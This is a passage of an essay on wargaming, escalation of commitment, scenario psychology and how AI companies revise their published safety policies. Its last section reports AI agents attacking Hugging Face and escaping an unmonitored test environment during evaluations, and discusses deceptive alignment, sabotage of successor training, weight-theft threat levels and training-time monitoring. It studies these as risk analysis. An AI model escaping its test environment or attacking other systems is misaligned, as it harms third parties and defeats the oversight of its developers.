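Psychologists have proposed a less reasonable cause of persistence, called escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive investing a company's money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students put the most money into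 a failing division when they had picked it themselves. Whyte (1993) sets out the standard explanation that people who feel responsible for a failing decision spend more to make it pay off and prove they were competent.

The finding is less secure than its fame suggests. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, one classed as failed and the other as mixed. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people who escalated cut back later, and that participants escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested a remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. The remedy was to give later decisions to someone who had not made the first one.

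Staw's students also learned of losses that had already happened. A wargame only predicts a loss, and an officer who dislikes the prediction can blame the rules. If Staw was right about responsibility, the people who wrote the plan, who are often the ones playing, are the least likely to act on a predicted loss.

### Paulus and the invasion of the Soviet Union

In late 1940, General Friedrich Paulus, the German army's head of operations, used a war game to test the preliminary plan for invading the Soviet Union. The officers who had drafted the plan led the groups in the game, according to the US Army history *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955). The first phase, on 29 November, covered the invasion and the battles near the border. The second began on 3 December and took the advance as far as Kiev and Minsk, and the third, on 7 December, dealt with the objectives beyond.

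In the third phase, Paulus's players ran short of troops. The Soviet Union widens from west to east, so an advancing army has to cover an ever longer front. The players found that German ground forces would hardly be strong enough to do this if the Red Army could keep resisting. This finding concerned the size of the army, and General Eduard Wagner prepared separate exercises on supply for December and January.

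Most German officers assumed that the Red Army could not keep resisting. The game did not test that assumption, because Paulus set the starting conditions for each phase, including the intelligence estimate. A planner could therefore accept everything the players had found and still keep the plan.

Paulus reported the results to General Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff. But Halder had already presented the plan to Hitler on 5 December, two days before the last phase, and Hitler had agreed to it. At a conference on 13 and 14 December, the chiefs of staff of the army groups and armies concluded that they would defeat the Soviet Union within eight to ten weeks. Hitler signed the directive on 18 December.

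Halder had also asked the chiefs of staff of the three army groups to study the campaign independently, but he told them to consider only how to defeat the Soviet forces in White Russia and the western Ukraine. Their studies therefore stopped short of the territory where Paulus's players had got into difficulty.

Hitler did revise the plan during those weeks. On 17 December he put the capture of Leningrad ahead of the advance on Moscow. He also received a study by General Georg Thomas, head of the armed forces' economic office, who warned that if the war dragged on, Germany would benefit only if it solved its transport problem and kept the civilian population working. Hitler recognised the study's value but made no basic change, and he still believed the war would be short.

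Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. In an entry from 11 August, quoted in Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, Halder wrote that the army had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. The Red Army had kept fighting, as Paulus had supposed it might in his finding.

It is unclear how seriously anyone took the finding at the time. The US Army history draws partly on studies that German generals, including Halder, wrote after the war, when they had good reason to make themselves look more clear-sighted than Hitler. Its account of the game ends with Paulus's report to Halder, so Hitler may never have heard the result.

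Neither Levy's work on routines nor Staw's on justifying past losses explains this case well, because the plan was too new to have become a routine and Germany had no losses in the Soviet Union to justify. Hitler had decided on the war in July, just after beating France in six weeks. The game made no visible difference, and the leaders' confidence explains that better than organisational habit does.

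### The Sigma games and the bombing of North Vietnam

American officials had more warning before they bombed North Vietnam. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of political and military games, called Sigma, about a growing war in Southeast Asia. It held two in 1964, the second in September. The archive record for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) describes the first, which ran from 6 to 9 April and was designed to test proposed American strategies. Three teams of about 15 people played two moves, and the control staff judged the results without fixed rules.

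Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the games kept ending the same way even when the players, scenarios and rules changed. The Blue team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, failed, and ended up in a long war that lost support at home. The director of a 1964 game said that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment from South Vietnamese air attacks and commando raids. That remark is narrower than the lesson people now take from the series, since American bombers could do far more damage than South Vietnamese ones.

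John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball wrote to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asking why they were considering an air campaign that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, attacked the games as useless and biased. Critics said the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotion and too little to calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

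Meanwhile, the military went on planning the air war. Poole and Andrade (2013) give the dates in *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official history. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended bombing North Vietnam in January 1964. The Pacific command submitted a detailed plan on 30 March, a week before the first game of the year, and the Chiefs approved it on 21 April, 12 days after the game ended. On 30 May they sent McNamara a list of 91 targets, which had grown to 94 by late August.

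This preparation made bombing easy to order. Officials had drawn up a target list and a draft resolution for Congress in May, according to The New York Times's reporting on the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. When Johnson wanted to retaliate in August for reported attacks on American ships, he could therefore do so on less than six hours' notice. But having a plan ready did not force him to use all of it. He had told the Joint Chiefs in March that the basic decisions would have to wait until after the November election, and sustained bombing began only in 1965.

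Brockner (1992) gives the American war in Vietnam as a possible example of escalating commitment. A hint of this appears in August 1964, when the Chiefs rejected advice to go slowly until they knew more about South Vietnam's government. They wrote that the United States was "already deeply involved". That could be an attempt to justify earlier decisions, or a sound argument that other allies would lose trust if America withdrew. Escalating commitment better explains the later years of the war, after the heavy American losses.

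The best evidence that the plan didn't depend on the games is how little it changed when a senior officer raised a similar doubt himself. Around the beginning of September, General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff, argued that if moderate pressure did not stop Hanoi from supporting the insurgents, it was illogical to expect more from severe pressure. The Chiefs could not dismiss his objection as the product of bad game rules, yet their paper of 7 September hardly departed from their earlier position.

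LeMay's side can reply that Johnson never tried the sudden, heavy blow the Chiefs had favoured, and instead increased the bombing gradually. The failure of gradual bombing fits the games' conclusion, but it doesn't prove that a heavier campaign would also have failed.

The Pentagon kept running the games after the government had made its decisions without them. According to the archive record for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, officers from lieutenant colonel to major general, and civilians of similar rank, played from 26 to 30 July 1965. On 28 July, during the game, President Johnson announced he was sending another 50,000 troops to Vietnam.

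### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US Joint Forces Command reversed the result of the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise. The exercise, held in July and August of that year, combined a computer simulation with live forces and cost about $250 million. The command wanted to try out new ways of fighting, including "effects-based operations", in which commanders choose actions for their expected effect on the enemy's whole system and not just for the targets they destroy.

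Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle so that Blue, the American side, could not intercept them, then attacked the approaching fleet with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The control staff refloated them and then restricted what Red could do. Van Riper gave up his command during the exercise and complained that officials would claim to have validated ideas that had failed.

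The command replied that it had thousands of troops waiting to carry out the live parts of the exercise, and that stopping after Red's early victory would have wasted the opportunity. This is a good reason to refloat the ships but a much weaker one to restrict Red afterwards, because the command could have learned from a second round with a free Red whether the first result was a fluke. Defenders have also argued that the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to shore and didn't represent their defences properly. If so, the sinkings are weaker evidence about the new concepts than Van Riper thought.

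In 2008 General James Mattis, who by then headed the command, told it to stop using effects-based operations. His reasons included Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006. The command had kept the idea for six years after Red's victory, and gave it up after a real war and under a commander who had not sponsored it. Both facts fit the view that exercises matter little, and the change of commander also fits Staw's findings about responsibility.

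### What the ignored games leave out

These cases are famous because the plans went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often planners listen. Suppose games expose a serious flaw in each of 100 plans. Planners fix 60 and ignore the warnings about the other 40, which then fail. Historians who study the failures will find that planners ignored a warning every time, even though planners heeded most of the warnings they received.

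Some planners did listen. The Japanese navy changed its route to Pearl Harbor after a game went badly. That change was easy to make, so it is compatible with a weaker form of the view, in which organisations accept a game's findings only when doing so requires little sacrifice. The American navy's decision to stop relying on a direct voyage to Manila is harder to reconcile with the weaker view, because it meant abandoning a garrison. If the 1933 game contributed as much as Friedman thinks, exercises can sometimes change plans even when the sacrifice is large.

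An exercise that planners ignore or restart can also strengthen support for the plan, because its sponsors can then say that they tested it. Van Riper complained about this. Someone who watched Red sink the fleet would discount that claim, but a budget official who heard only that a $250 million exercise had ended in a Blue victory might believe it. Paulus's game may likewise have made the chiefs of staff who met six days after its last phase more confident of a quick victory, though there is no way to know. There is much better evidence that these exercises failed to correct a plan than that they did no harm.

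### What to expect from AI companies

If organisations fix their plans whatever their exercises show, an AI company's plans would follow its capital commitments, its competitors and public incidents more closely than its exercise findings. A company that has ordered chips and data centres years ahead has a strong reason to keep believing that a rival is close behind, because that belief helps justify the spending. A competitor's new model would change the company's release schedule within weeks. A publicised break-in would change its security rules, even if an exercise had exposed the same weakness a year earlier.

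In the earlier example, players steal a model by bribing an engineer. If this view is right, a company that has already committed its security budget to network defences will record the finding and keep its plan, perhaps adding a training course, until somebody bribes an engineer at a real company. The prediction would fail if the company moved a large part of the budget soon after the exercise, when no incident, rival or regulator had given it another reason to.

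Routines should matter less at AI companies than they did in the German army, because the companies are young and a playbook is easy to rewrite, but commitments to investors and suppliers may matter more. A company could therefore revise its written assumptions often while hardly changing what it builds or how fast.

Comparing successive versions of companies' published safety policies can partly test the theory, but the comparison is biased in the theory's favour because incidents and product releases are public, while most exercises are private. If a company changed its policy because of an exercise in March and a rival released a model in April, an outsider would probably attribute the change to the rival's release.

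The date of a change can also be misleading about where its content came from. Reported attacks at sea determined when Johnson ordered air strikes in August 1964, but planners had chosen the available targets months earlier. An AI company might likewise leave its plans unchanged after an exercise, then use the response its staff had rehearsed when a real incident forced it to act. Its plans would seem to follow from the incident, even though the exercise had supplied the assumptions about who was responsible and what to do.

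## Whether playing a scenario changes what people believe about a rival

The dispute over whether exercises harden or expose assumptions is partly about psychology. Someone who spends a day acting as if a rival were three months behind might become more confident that it is, or might notice how much depended on that number. Psychologists have found signs of both effects, mostly in students thinking about elections, firefighters or business forecasts. Their experiments show how an exercise could affect people's beliefs, but not how often this happens in a real planning staff.

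### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reports asking 97 undergraduates, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's record. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

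Koehler reviewed studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people become more confident that a possibility is true after they explain or imagine it. In Koehler's account, they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, so they give less consideration to the alternatives. If this is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

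Players in a wargame have to accept its premises. If the premise is that a rival has stolen their model, they end the exercise with a detailed picture of a successful theft and no comparable picture of a failed one.

The effect could be weaker or stronger in planners than in Carroll's students. Planners know much more about their subject, which should make them harder to sway, but they also spend longer in the scenario, with colleagues who take it as seriously as they do.

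### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Extra confidence would do less harm if people dropped it when reminded that the scenario was invented. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested something close to this on Stanford undergraduates in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. Each student read a booklet with two short case studies, one about a successful firefighter and one about an unsuccessful one, including both men's answers to a risk-taking test. The successful firefighter took more risks in half of the booklets and was more cautious in the other half. The researchers later told some students that the evidence was fictitious and that other students had received the opposite version.

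In the first experiment, with 70 students, everyone who read the cases also wrote an explanation of the pattern. Learning that the pattern was made up weakened their belief in it only slightly, and the change could have been chance. The second experiment, which had usable answers from 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation. One measure was how much more often the students expected good firefighters than bad ones to choose the risky option on new questions. The averages, in percentage points, were as follows.

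| What the students did | Read that risk-takers do better | Read that cautious men do better | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the pattern, then learned that it was invented | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned that it was invented, without explaining it | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

After the debriefing, about 45% of the original gap remained among students who had not written an explanation, and about 84% remained among those who had. A debriefing that worked perfectly would have left both gaps close to zero.

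Students could easily explain both patterns. Some explained why risk-takers do better by describing a hero who goes into a fire while a timid colleague watches people die. Others explained the opposite by describing a professional who weighs the dangers before acting. One student who had read that risk-takers do better warned the researchers that they would never convince anybody of the opposite, although half of the sample had read the opposite and many of them believed it.

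The discussion after a wargame is meant to explain what happened. If Red wins because the control staff gave it stolen chips, the players will talk about why stolen chips were decisive, and they may still find their explanation persuasive after everyone has agreed that the chips were fictional. Tešić and Hahn note that people find simple explanations easier to believe, so a simple one may be especially hard to give up.

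Carroll found that explaining an event added nothing to the effect of imagining it. This doesn't contradict the firefighter result, because Carroll measured how likely an event seemed, while Anderson and colleagues measured how much of a belief remained after the evidence for it was discredited.

The comparison with wargames is imperfect because the students at first had no reason to doubt the case studies. Players know from the start that the scenario is invented, so they may never form such a strong belief. Anderson and colleagues also accept that persistence can be reasonable, since a made-up case can draw attention to a real cause that someone had overlooked, such as a rival's access to smuggled chips. But this can't justify the whole result, because the two groups of students held on to opposite conclusions and at least one of them was wrong.

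### One scenario or several

Unlike the participants in these experiments, who were asked to dwell on one possibility, scenario planners consider several. Supporters of the method say this makes planners less sure of any single forecast.

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) tested whether working with scenarios changed MBA students' forecasts of quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. Afterward, the students gave wider ranges around their best guesses. A planner affected in the same way might first say that a rival will catch up in 6 to 12 months, then widen the range to 4 to 18 months.

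Schoemaker thought that scenarios use one bias to counter another. Most people are overconfident, so the range of outcomes they expect is too narrow. People also tend to find a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, although the whole story can't be more likely than any part of it. A vivid story about an extreme outcome therefore makes that outcome seem likelier than it should, which widens the range. On this account, imagining one future makes it seem likelier, as with the students who imagined a Carter victory, but much the same tendency makes people less sure what will happen when they imagine several very different futures.

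However, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite when they had psychology undergraduates forecast social trends such as Chicago's murder rate over several decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the results conflict because Schoemaker had no control group and his students were more familiar with what they were forecasting.

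Scenario planning may also make people less sensitive to wording. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that it reduced framing bias among 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a 70% chance that a rival is still behind or a 30% chance that it has caught up. A planner who is less prone to this bias can still have the wrong estimate of those odds. Scenario planning also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves.

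Using several scenarios can also create a new error. Hirt and Markman write that merely asking people to think about a specific future event makes it seem more likely to them. If this happens with every scenario in a set, the total probability will be too high. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that scenario exercises led some experts to give probabilities that summed to more than one.

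Suppose a planner lists dates when a rival might match the company's best model and estimates how likely each one is. The planner then spends an hour considering each date and estimates its likelihood again.

| When the rival catches up | Before | After imagining each in turn | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 20% | 35% | 26% |
| In 6 to 12 months | 50% | 60% | 44% |
| Later or never | 30% | 40% | 30% |
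| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

The planner has learned nothing about the rival. But if the company brings forward its security upgrade whenever the chance of a match within six months exceeds 30%, it will do so because of the 35% estimate, even though the rescaled figure is below the threshold. Someone who writes the three numbers side by side will probably notice that they total more than 100%, but a company may miss this if it gives each scenario to a different team and nobody adds up the results.

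### Experts with a real decision to inform

Phadnis and colleagues studied conditions closer to those of a working planning staff than the student experiments did. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in. The participants were company executives, government planners and other specialists, and they knew that the agencies would consider their advice. Each expert answered a questionnaire before and after spending the morning on one scenario of the next 30 years. In the afternoon, the experts saw how the projects had fared in the other scenarios, then answered the questionnaire a third time.

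At a workshop for a seaport, 71% of the experts' judgments changed after a single scenario. When an expert's group had found a project useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable. When the group had found the project wasteful, 69% were unfavourable. So the scenario tended to move opinions toward the group's findings, although roughly a third of these changes went the other way. The experts had also just voted on the same projects as part of the group, and some may simply have repeated their votes.

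After the experts had seen several scenarios, their average confidence was 81.4%, almost the same as the 81.1% at the start, but 69% of their individual judgments had changed. Someone who measured only their confidence would have wrongly concluded that the day had no effect.

The third workshop measured how much flexibility experts wanted in a strategy, which may matter more to a standing plan. Its 27 experts chose between strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for a general purpose. The share of their recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the scenarios to 50% afterwards. Security planners might likewise leave an exercise as sure as ever about a rival but prefer a plan that depends less on being right.

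None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of ordinary discussion might have changed the experts' views just as much. The experts were also not accountable for their recommendations, and planners who have to defend a budget may be less willing to change their minds. Experts who began certain were much less likely to revise their judgments. In the port workshop, those who began completely certain changed only 37% of their judgments after one scenario. Their confidence could only stay the same or fall, which left less room for change, but the result still suggests that an exercise would have the least effect on a chief executive who is already convinced that a rival is close behind, whatever the evidence shows.

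### Studies of people who played wargames

In *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) made an early attempt to find out whether wargames have such effects. They surveyed 82 of the 148 people who played in nine political and military games run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1958 and 1964. The players included academics, military officers and diplomats. Most respondents were enthusiastic about the games. When asked how playing a game would affect a decision-maker who later faced a similar crisis, 77% thought the person would see more options and 4% thought fewer.

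Barringer and Whaley also included a less subjective test in the survey. They asked 14 questions about events from the games and compared the answers of people who had played the relevant game with everyone else's. They found no significant differences and took this as support for the view that playing doesn't narrow a person's choices.

Survey respondents who had played a game were sometimes more likely than others to expect its events to happen in reality. In one game, a civil war in Angola set off a chain reaction across Africa. All eight of its players thought this would probably happen in reality, compared with 34 of the other 62 respondents. In another game, the United States acted on Israel's behalf while also seeking a settlement through the United Nations. Five of its seven players predicted that policy, compared with 13 of 56 others. A game about a revolt in Iran had the opposite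 result. American and Soviet forces both intervened in the game, but none of its eight players expected them to do so in reality, while 12 of 60 others did.

Barringer and Whaley gave a 15% probability that the Angola difference was due to chance. This looks much too high. Of the 70 people who answered, 42 said yes, so if playing made no difference, the probability that all eight players would be among them is

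$$\frac{42}{70} \times \frac{41}{69} \times \cdots \times \frac{35}{63} \approx 0.013.$$

With 14 questions, the probability that at least one would produce a result this rare by chance is about 16%, if the questions are independent. The Israel answers make luck a somewhat less plausible explanation, but groups of seven or eight are too small to show whether luck explains the results. If playing raised the share of people who expected a chain reaction from 55% to 80%, all eight players would say yes only 17% of the time ($0.8^8$). A result of fewer than eight would be hard to tell from chance, so a survey this small would usually miss even an effect that large.

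Also, no one asked the players what they believed beforehand. About 40% of the respondents had joined their games as experts on the region involved. The Angola players may therefore have expected a chain reaction because of what they already knew about Africa, and the organisers may have invited them for that knowledge.

On a scale from 0 to 6, the players rated gaming 4.2 for finding unexpected policy options but 3.4 for working out how other countries would react to American moves. They apparently trusted the games more to widen their own choices than to predict an adversary's reactions. Barringer and Whaley also observed that players who found a scenario's future unfamiliar tended to fall back on their own assumptions about the present. A far-fetched scenario may therefore change beliefs less than a plausible but wrong one.

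Waddington and three colleagues randomly assigned 141 college students either to play *Defcon*, a video game that simulates nuclear war, or to read an article, and measured their attitudes to nuclear weapons before and after. The two groups changed differently on three items, and people who seldom played games changed more than frequent players. Because the students were assigned randomly, it is reasonable to attribute the difference between the groups to the game. But the study measured attitudes to nuclear weapons, not estimates of what an opponent can do, and the students were not planning anything.

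### Why better evidence is hard to get

Wargames seldom produce enough comparable observations to show whether playing changes what people believe. A dozen officials in the same game hear the same arguments and are bound by the same rulings, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to twelve. The staff may also change the scenario before the next session. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, argue that wargames could borrow from experimental social science by paying more attention to repetition, control and whether results apply elsewhere. The MIT players had already said in the 1960s that research would require many replays and a standard role for the control staff.

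Rohrer (2023), in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, proposes having many people play the same scenario alone under the same rules, which would quickly produce a distribution of results. In a study of beliefs, this would give independent observations but remove the arguments between players, which may be what changes people's minds.

People who agree to play also tend to be unusually interested in the subject or in games, and sponsors often choose them for their expertise. Random assignment can make comparisons within such a group fair, but the results may not hold for people who avoid the exercises, such as a vice-president who dislikes role-play and sends a deputy.

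David Banks, who teaches wargaming at King's College London, says in Lux Capital's *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming* that there is very little research on wargames in education. He mostly blames incentives. The 25 professionals he interviewed worried about bias and had sophisticated ways to deal with it, but their jobs rewarded them for building the next game, not for publishing what they knew. Banks also thinks players won't play authentically unless the game absorbs them. If Koehler is right that treating a hypothesis as true makes people more confident in it, the most absorbing games may also leave players most convinced of the games' premises.

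### Playing Red, and writing down the odds

It is unclear whether people who play an adversary come to believe different things from people who face it. Red players have to treat the adversary's capabilities as their own, which by Koehler's reasoning should make those capabilities seem more real. But a Red player who tries six plans and sees four fail also learns about limits on the adversary that Blue may never see. Barringer and Whaley could have examined this, since 19 of their respondents had played on Soviet teams, but they compared answers by game, not by role. A fairer test would assign roles at random and ask both sides for the same probabilities before and after play.

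People may defend a probability once they have written it down. Anderson and colleagues considered whether this had happened to their students, who had to rate the relationship between risk-taking and success before learning that the cases were invented. They thought it unlikely, partly because beliefs had also persisted in an earlier experiment that used the same materials without the rating. But the students answered anonymously, and an executive who has told the board that there is a 70% chance of a rival catching up has more reason to defend that number.

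Without a record of what they believed beforehand, people can't reliably tell whether a game has changed their beliefs. Planners whose doubt about an assumption fell from 5% to 1.3% during a game, as in the earlier example, may sincerely report that the game only confirmed what they had always thought.

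## Whether AI companies revise the adversaries their written plans assume

AI companies' published safety policies partly substitute for the missing records of what their planners believe. In each dated version, a company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do about them.

Three companies have revised their policies often enough, or for clear enough reasons, to compare. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to May 2026. Google DeepMind has published at least four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

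No public account seems to link any adversary in these policies to a wargame or tabletop exercise, but outsiders can check whether companies revise their written assumptions in response to evidence, and how long that takes.

### Who might steal a model

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report that sorts potential thieves into five levels of capability and gives each a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should be enough to stop them. In rough terms, the attackers are:

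1. amateurs
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. the hackers of the most capable states, on routine operations
5. the same states when the theft is a top priority.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the original report, the researchers identified 38 distinct attacks and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

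A company that aims for SL3 has decided either that no state will make a serious attempt or that it will accept the loss if one does. Outsiders can't easily compare that decision with the company's actual defences. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that the security level AI companies have reached is not public.

Anthropic's main security standard, ASL-3, is part of a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. At first, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled engineer at the company from stealing the weights.

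Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was worried that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards) was a more likely route to that than theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

However, theft can be less likely than a jailbreak and still be the bigger problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that someone finds a universal jailbreak, which the company fixes after 14 days, and a 2% chance that an insider steals the weights and publishes them. Nobody can recall published weights. Over the following year, the expected number of days on which anyone can use an unguarded model is

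$$0.10 \times 14 = 1.4 \quad \text{for the jailbreak,} \qquad 0.02 \times 365 = 7.3 \quad \text{for the theft.}$$

In this invented example, theft is one-fifth as likely but causes about five times as much exposure. Anthropic could reply that a spy would give the weights to one government, which would keep them to itself. That may well be right, but the exclusion then depends on an assumption about the thief's intent, which is the hardest kind to check.

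An insider can also do damage without taking the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the attacker scale to research ideas, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Such leaks matter little for biological weapons, but they could matter a great deal to a company whose plans depend on staying ahead of a rival.

Anthropic took a stricter view of insiders when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It recommended that developers whose AI systems could automate the work of large research teams show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use those systems to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to the chief executive too. It also recommended roughly SL4 security for these systems. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic itself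 planned to research defences against the best-resourced attackers and to log all critical development work so that AI could search the records for insider threats.

Eleven months after Anthropic narrowed its standard in a footnote, Google DeepMind broadened its own in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security bar for misuse risks to a new "Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The two companies may disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 presumably still covers an ordinary disgruntled employee, and Google DeepMind may not expect Level 2+ to stop a trained spy.

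In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included simulated attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. Seven months later, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. This is the closest thing to a link between an exercise and a revision. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention the simulations, which may have shown that such insiders were too expensive to stop or may have played no part in the decision.

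### Misuse by states

State-linked misuse of AI models has had little visible effect on these security standards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for cyberespionage. This showed that states were interested in the company's models, but the group had used a product rather than stolen model weights, so the incident didn't contradict the reasoning behind ASL-3. In the entries on its policy page up to May 2026, Anthropic doesn't give such misuse or an attempted theft as the reason for any change.

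State-sponsored attackers do appear in Anthropic's plans for model red-teaming. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic hoped this could help it stay ahead of even these attackers. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

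The comparison shows how the system performs against bounty hunters. It doesn't measure what a large team could find if a state assigned it to the same problem for a year. Anthropic's goal was still reasonable, because it can measure bounty hunters but not a foreign intelligence service. But the assumption that doing better than bounty hunters helps against an intelligence service remains untested.

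### The company's own models

Anthropic treated its own models as a possible adversary from the start. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would have triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered required ASL-3. Anthropic gave up this assumption after 13 months, without a public incident forcing it to.

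The companies then became more concerned about deception and sabotage. Google DeepMind addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, in February 2025, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite included models that could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence people use to judge their safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 made loss of control one of four risk categories. All three companies had therefore written about models that work against their developers before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

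The companies nevertheless seem to have run their tests on more optimistic assumptions, including that a model would stay inside its test environment and that the company could monitor a test less closely than a product with millions of users. These assumptions are inferred from how the companies ran the tests, not taken from a written policy. The Hugging Face attack contradicted the first, as did the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that those break-ins also happened during evaluations. The second assumption was also wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

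OpenAI had used its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. But a model that attacks another company during a test does its damage before that decision. OpenAI had identified the right adversary by May but was mainly guarding against it at release instead of during testing.

OpenAI reacted quickly. When it disclosed its role in the attack, it promised to review the incident with two of its safety bodies under the framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, 29 days after it found that its agents were probably responsible. By then it had also paused some training, put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, and made close monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

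The monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power. On a fixed budget, that leaves $1/1.2$, or about 83%, of the computing power for training. Suppose that an escape would cost the company as much as two whole runs and that monitoring would reliably prevent it. Monitoring is then worth its cost if the chance of an escape during a run is greater than

$$\frac{0.2}{2} = 10\%.$$

Before July, OpenAI's staff could have believed in good faith that the chance was lower. That belief would have been hard to hold afterwards, at least about models with strong hacking skills.

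OpenAI had other reasons for the changes besides the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited rapid progress in the company's internal research and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. A test result could have led to some of the same measures without any break-in. It's unclear how many of the measures will last. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argued that the bigger test would be whether OpenAI made its emergency safeguards permanent in the next version of the framework.

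Anthropic's response is harder to find in its main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on isolating models and monitoring them during training and evaluations, but the policy changes it lists concern capability thresholds, reporting dates, redactions and governance. A company can tighten its test environments without amending its policy, so the policy's wording doesn't reliably show what Anthropic's engineers did that summer.

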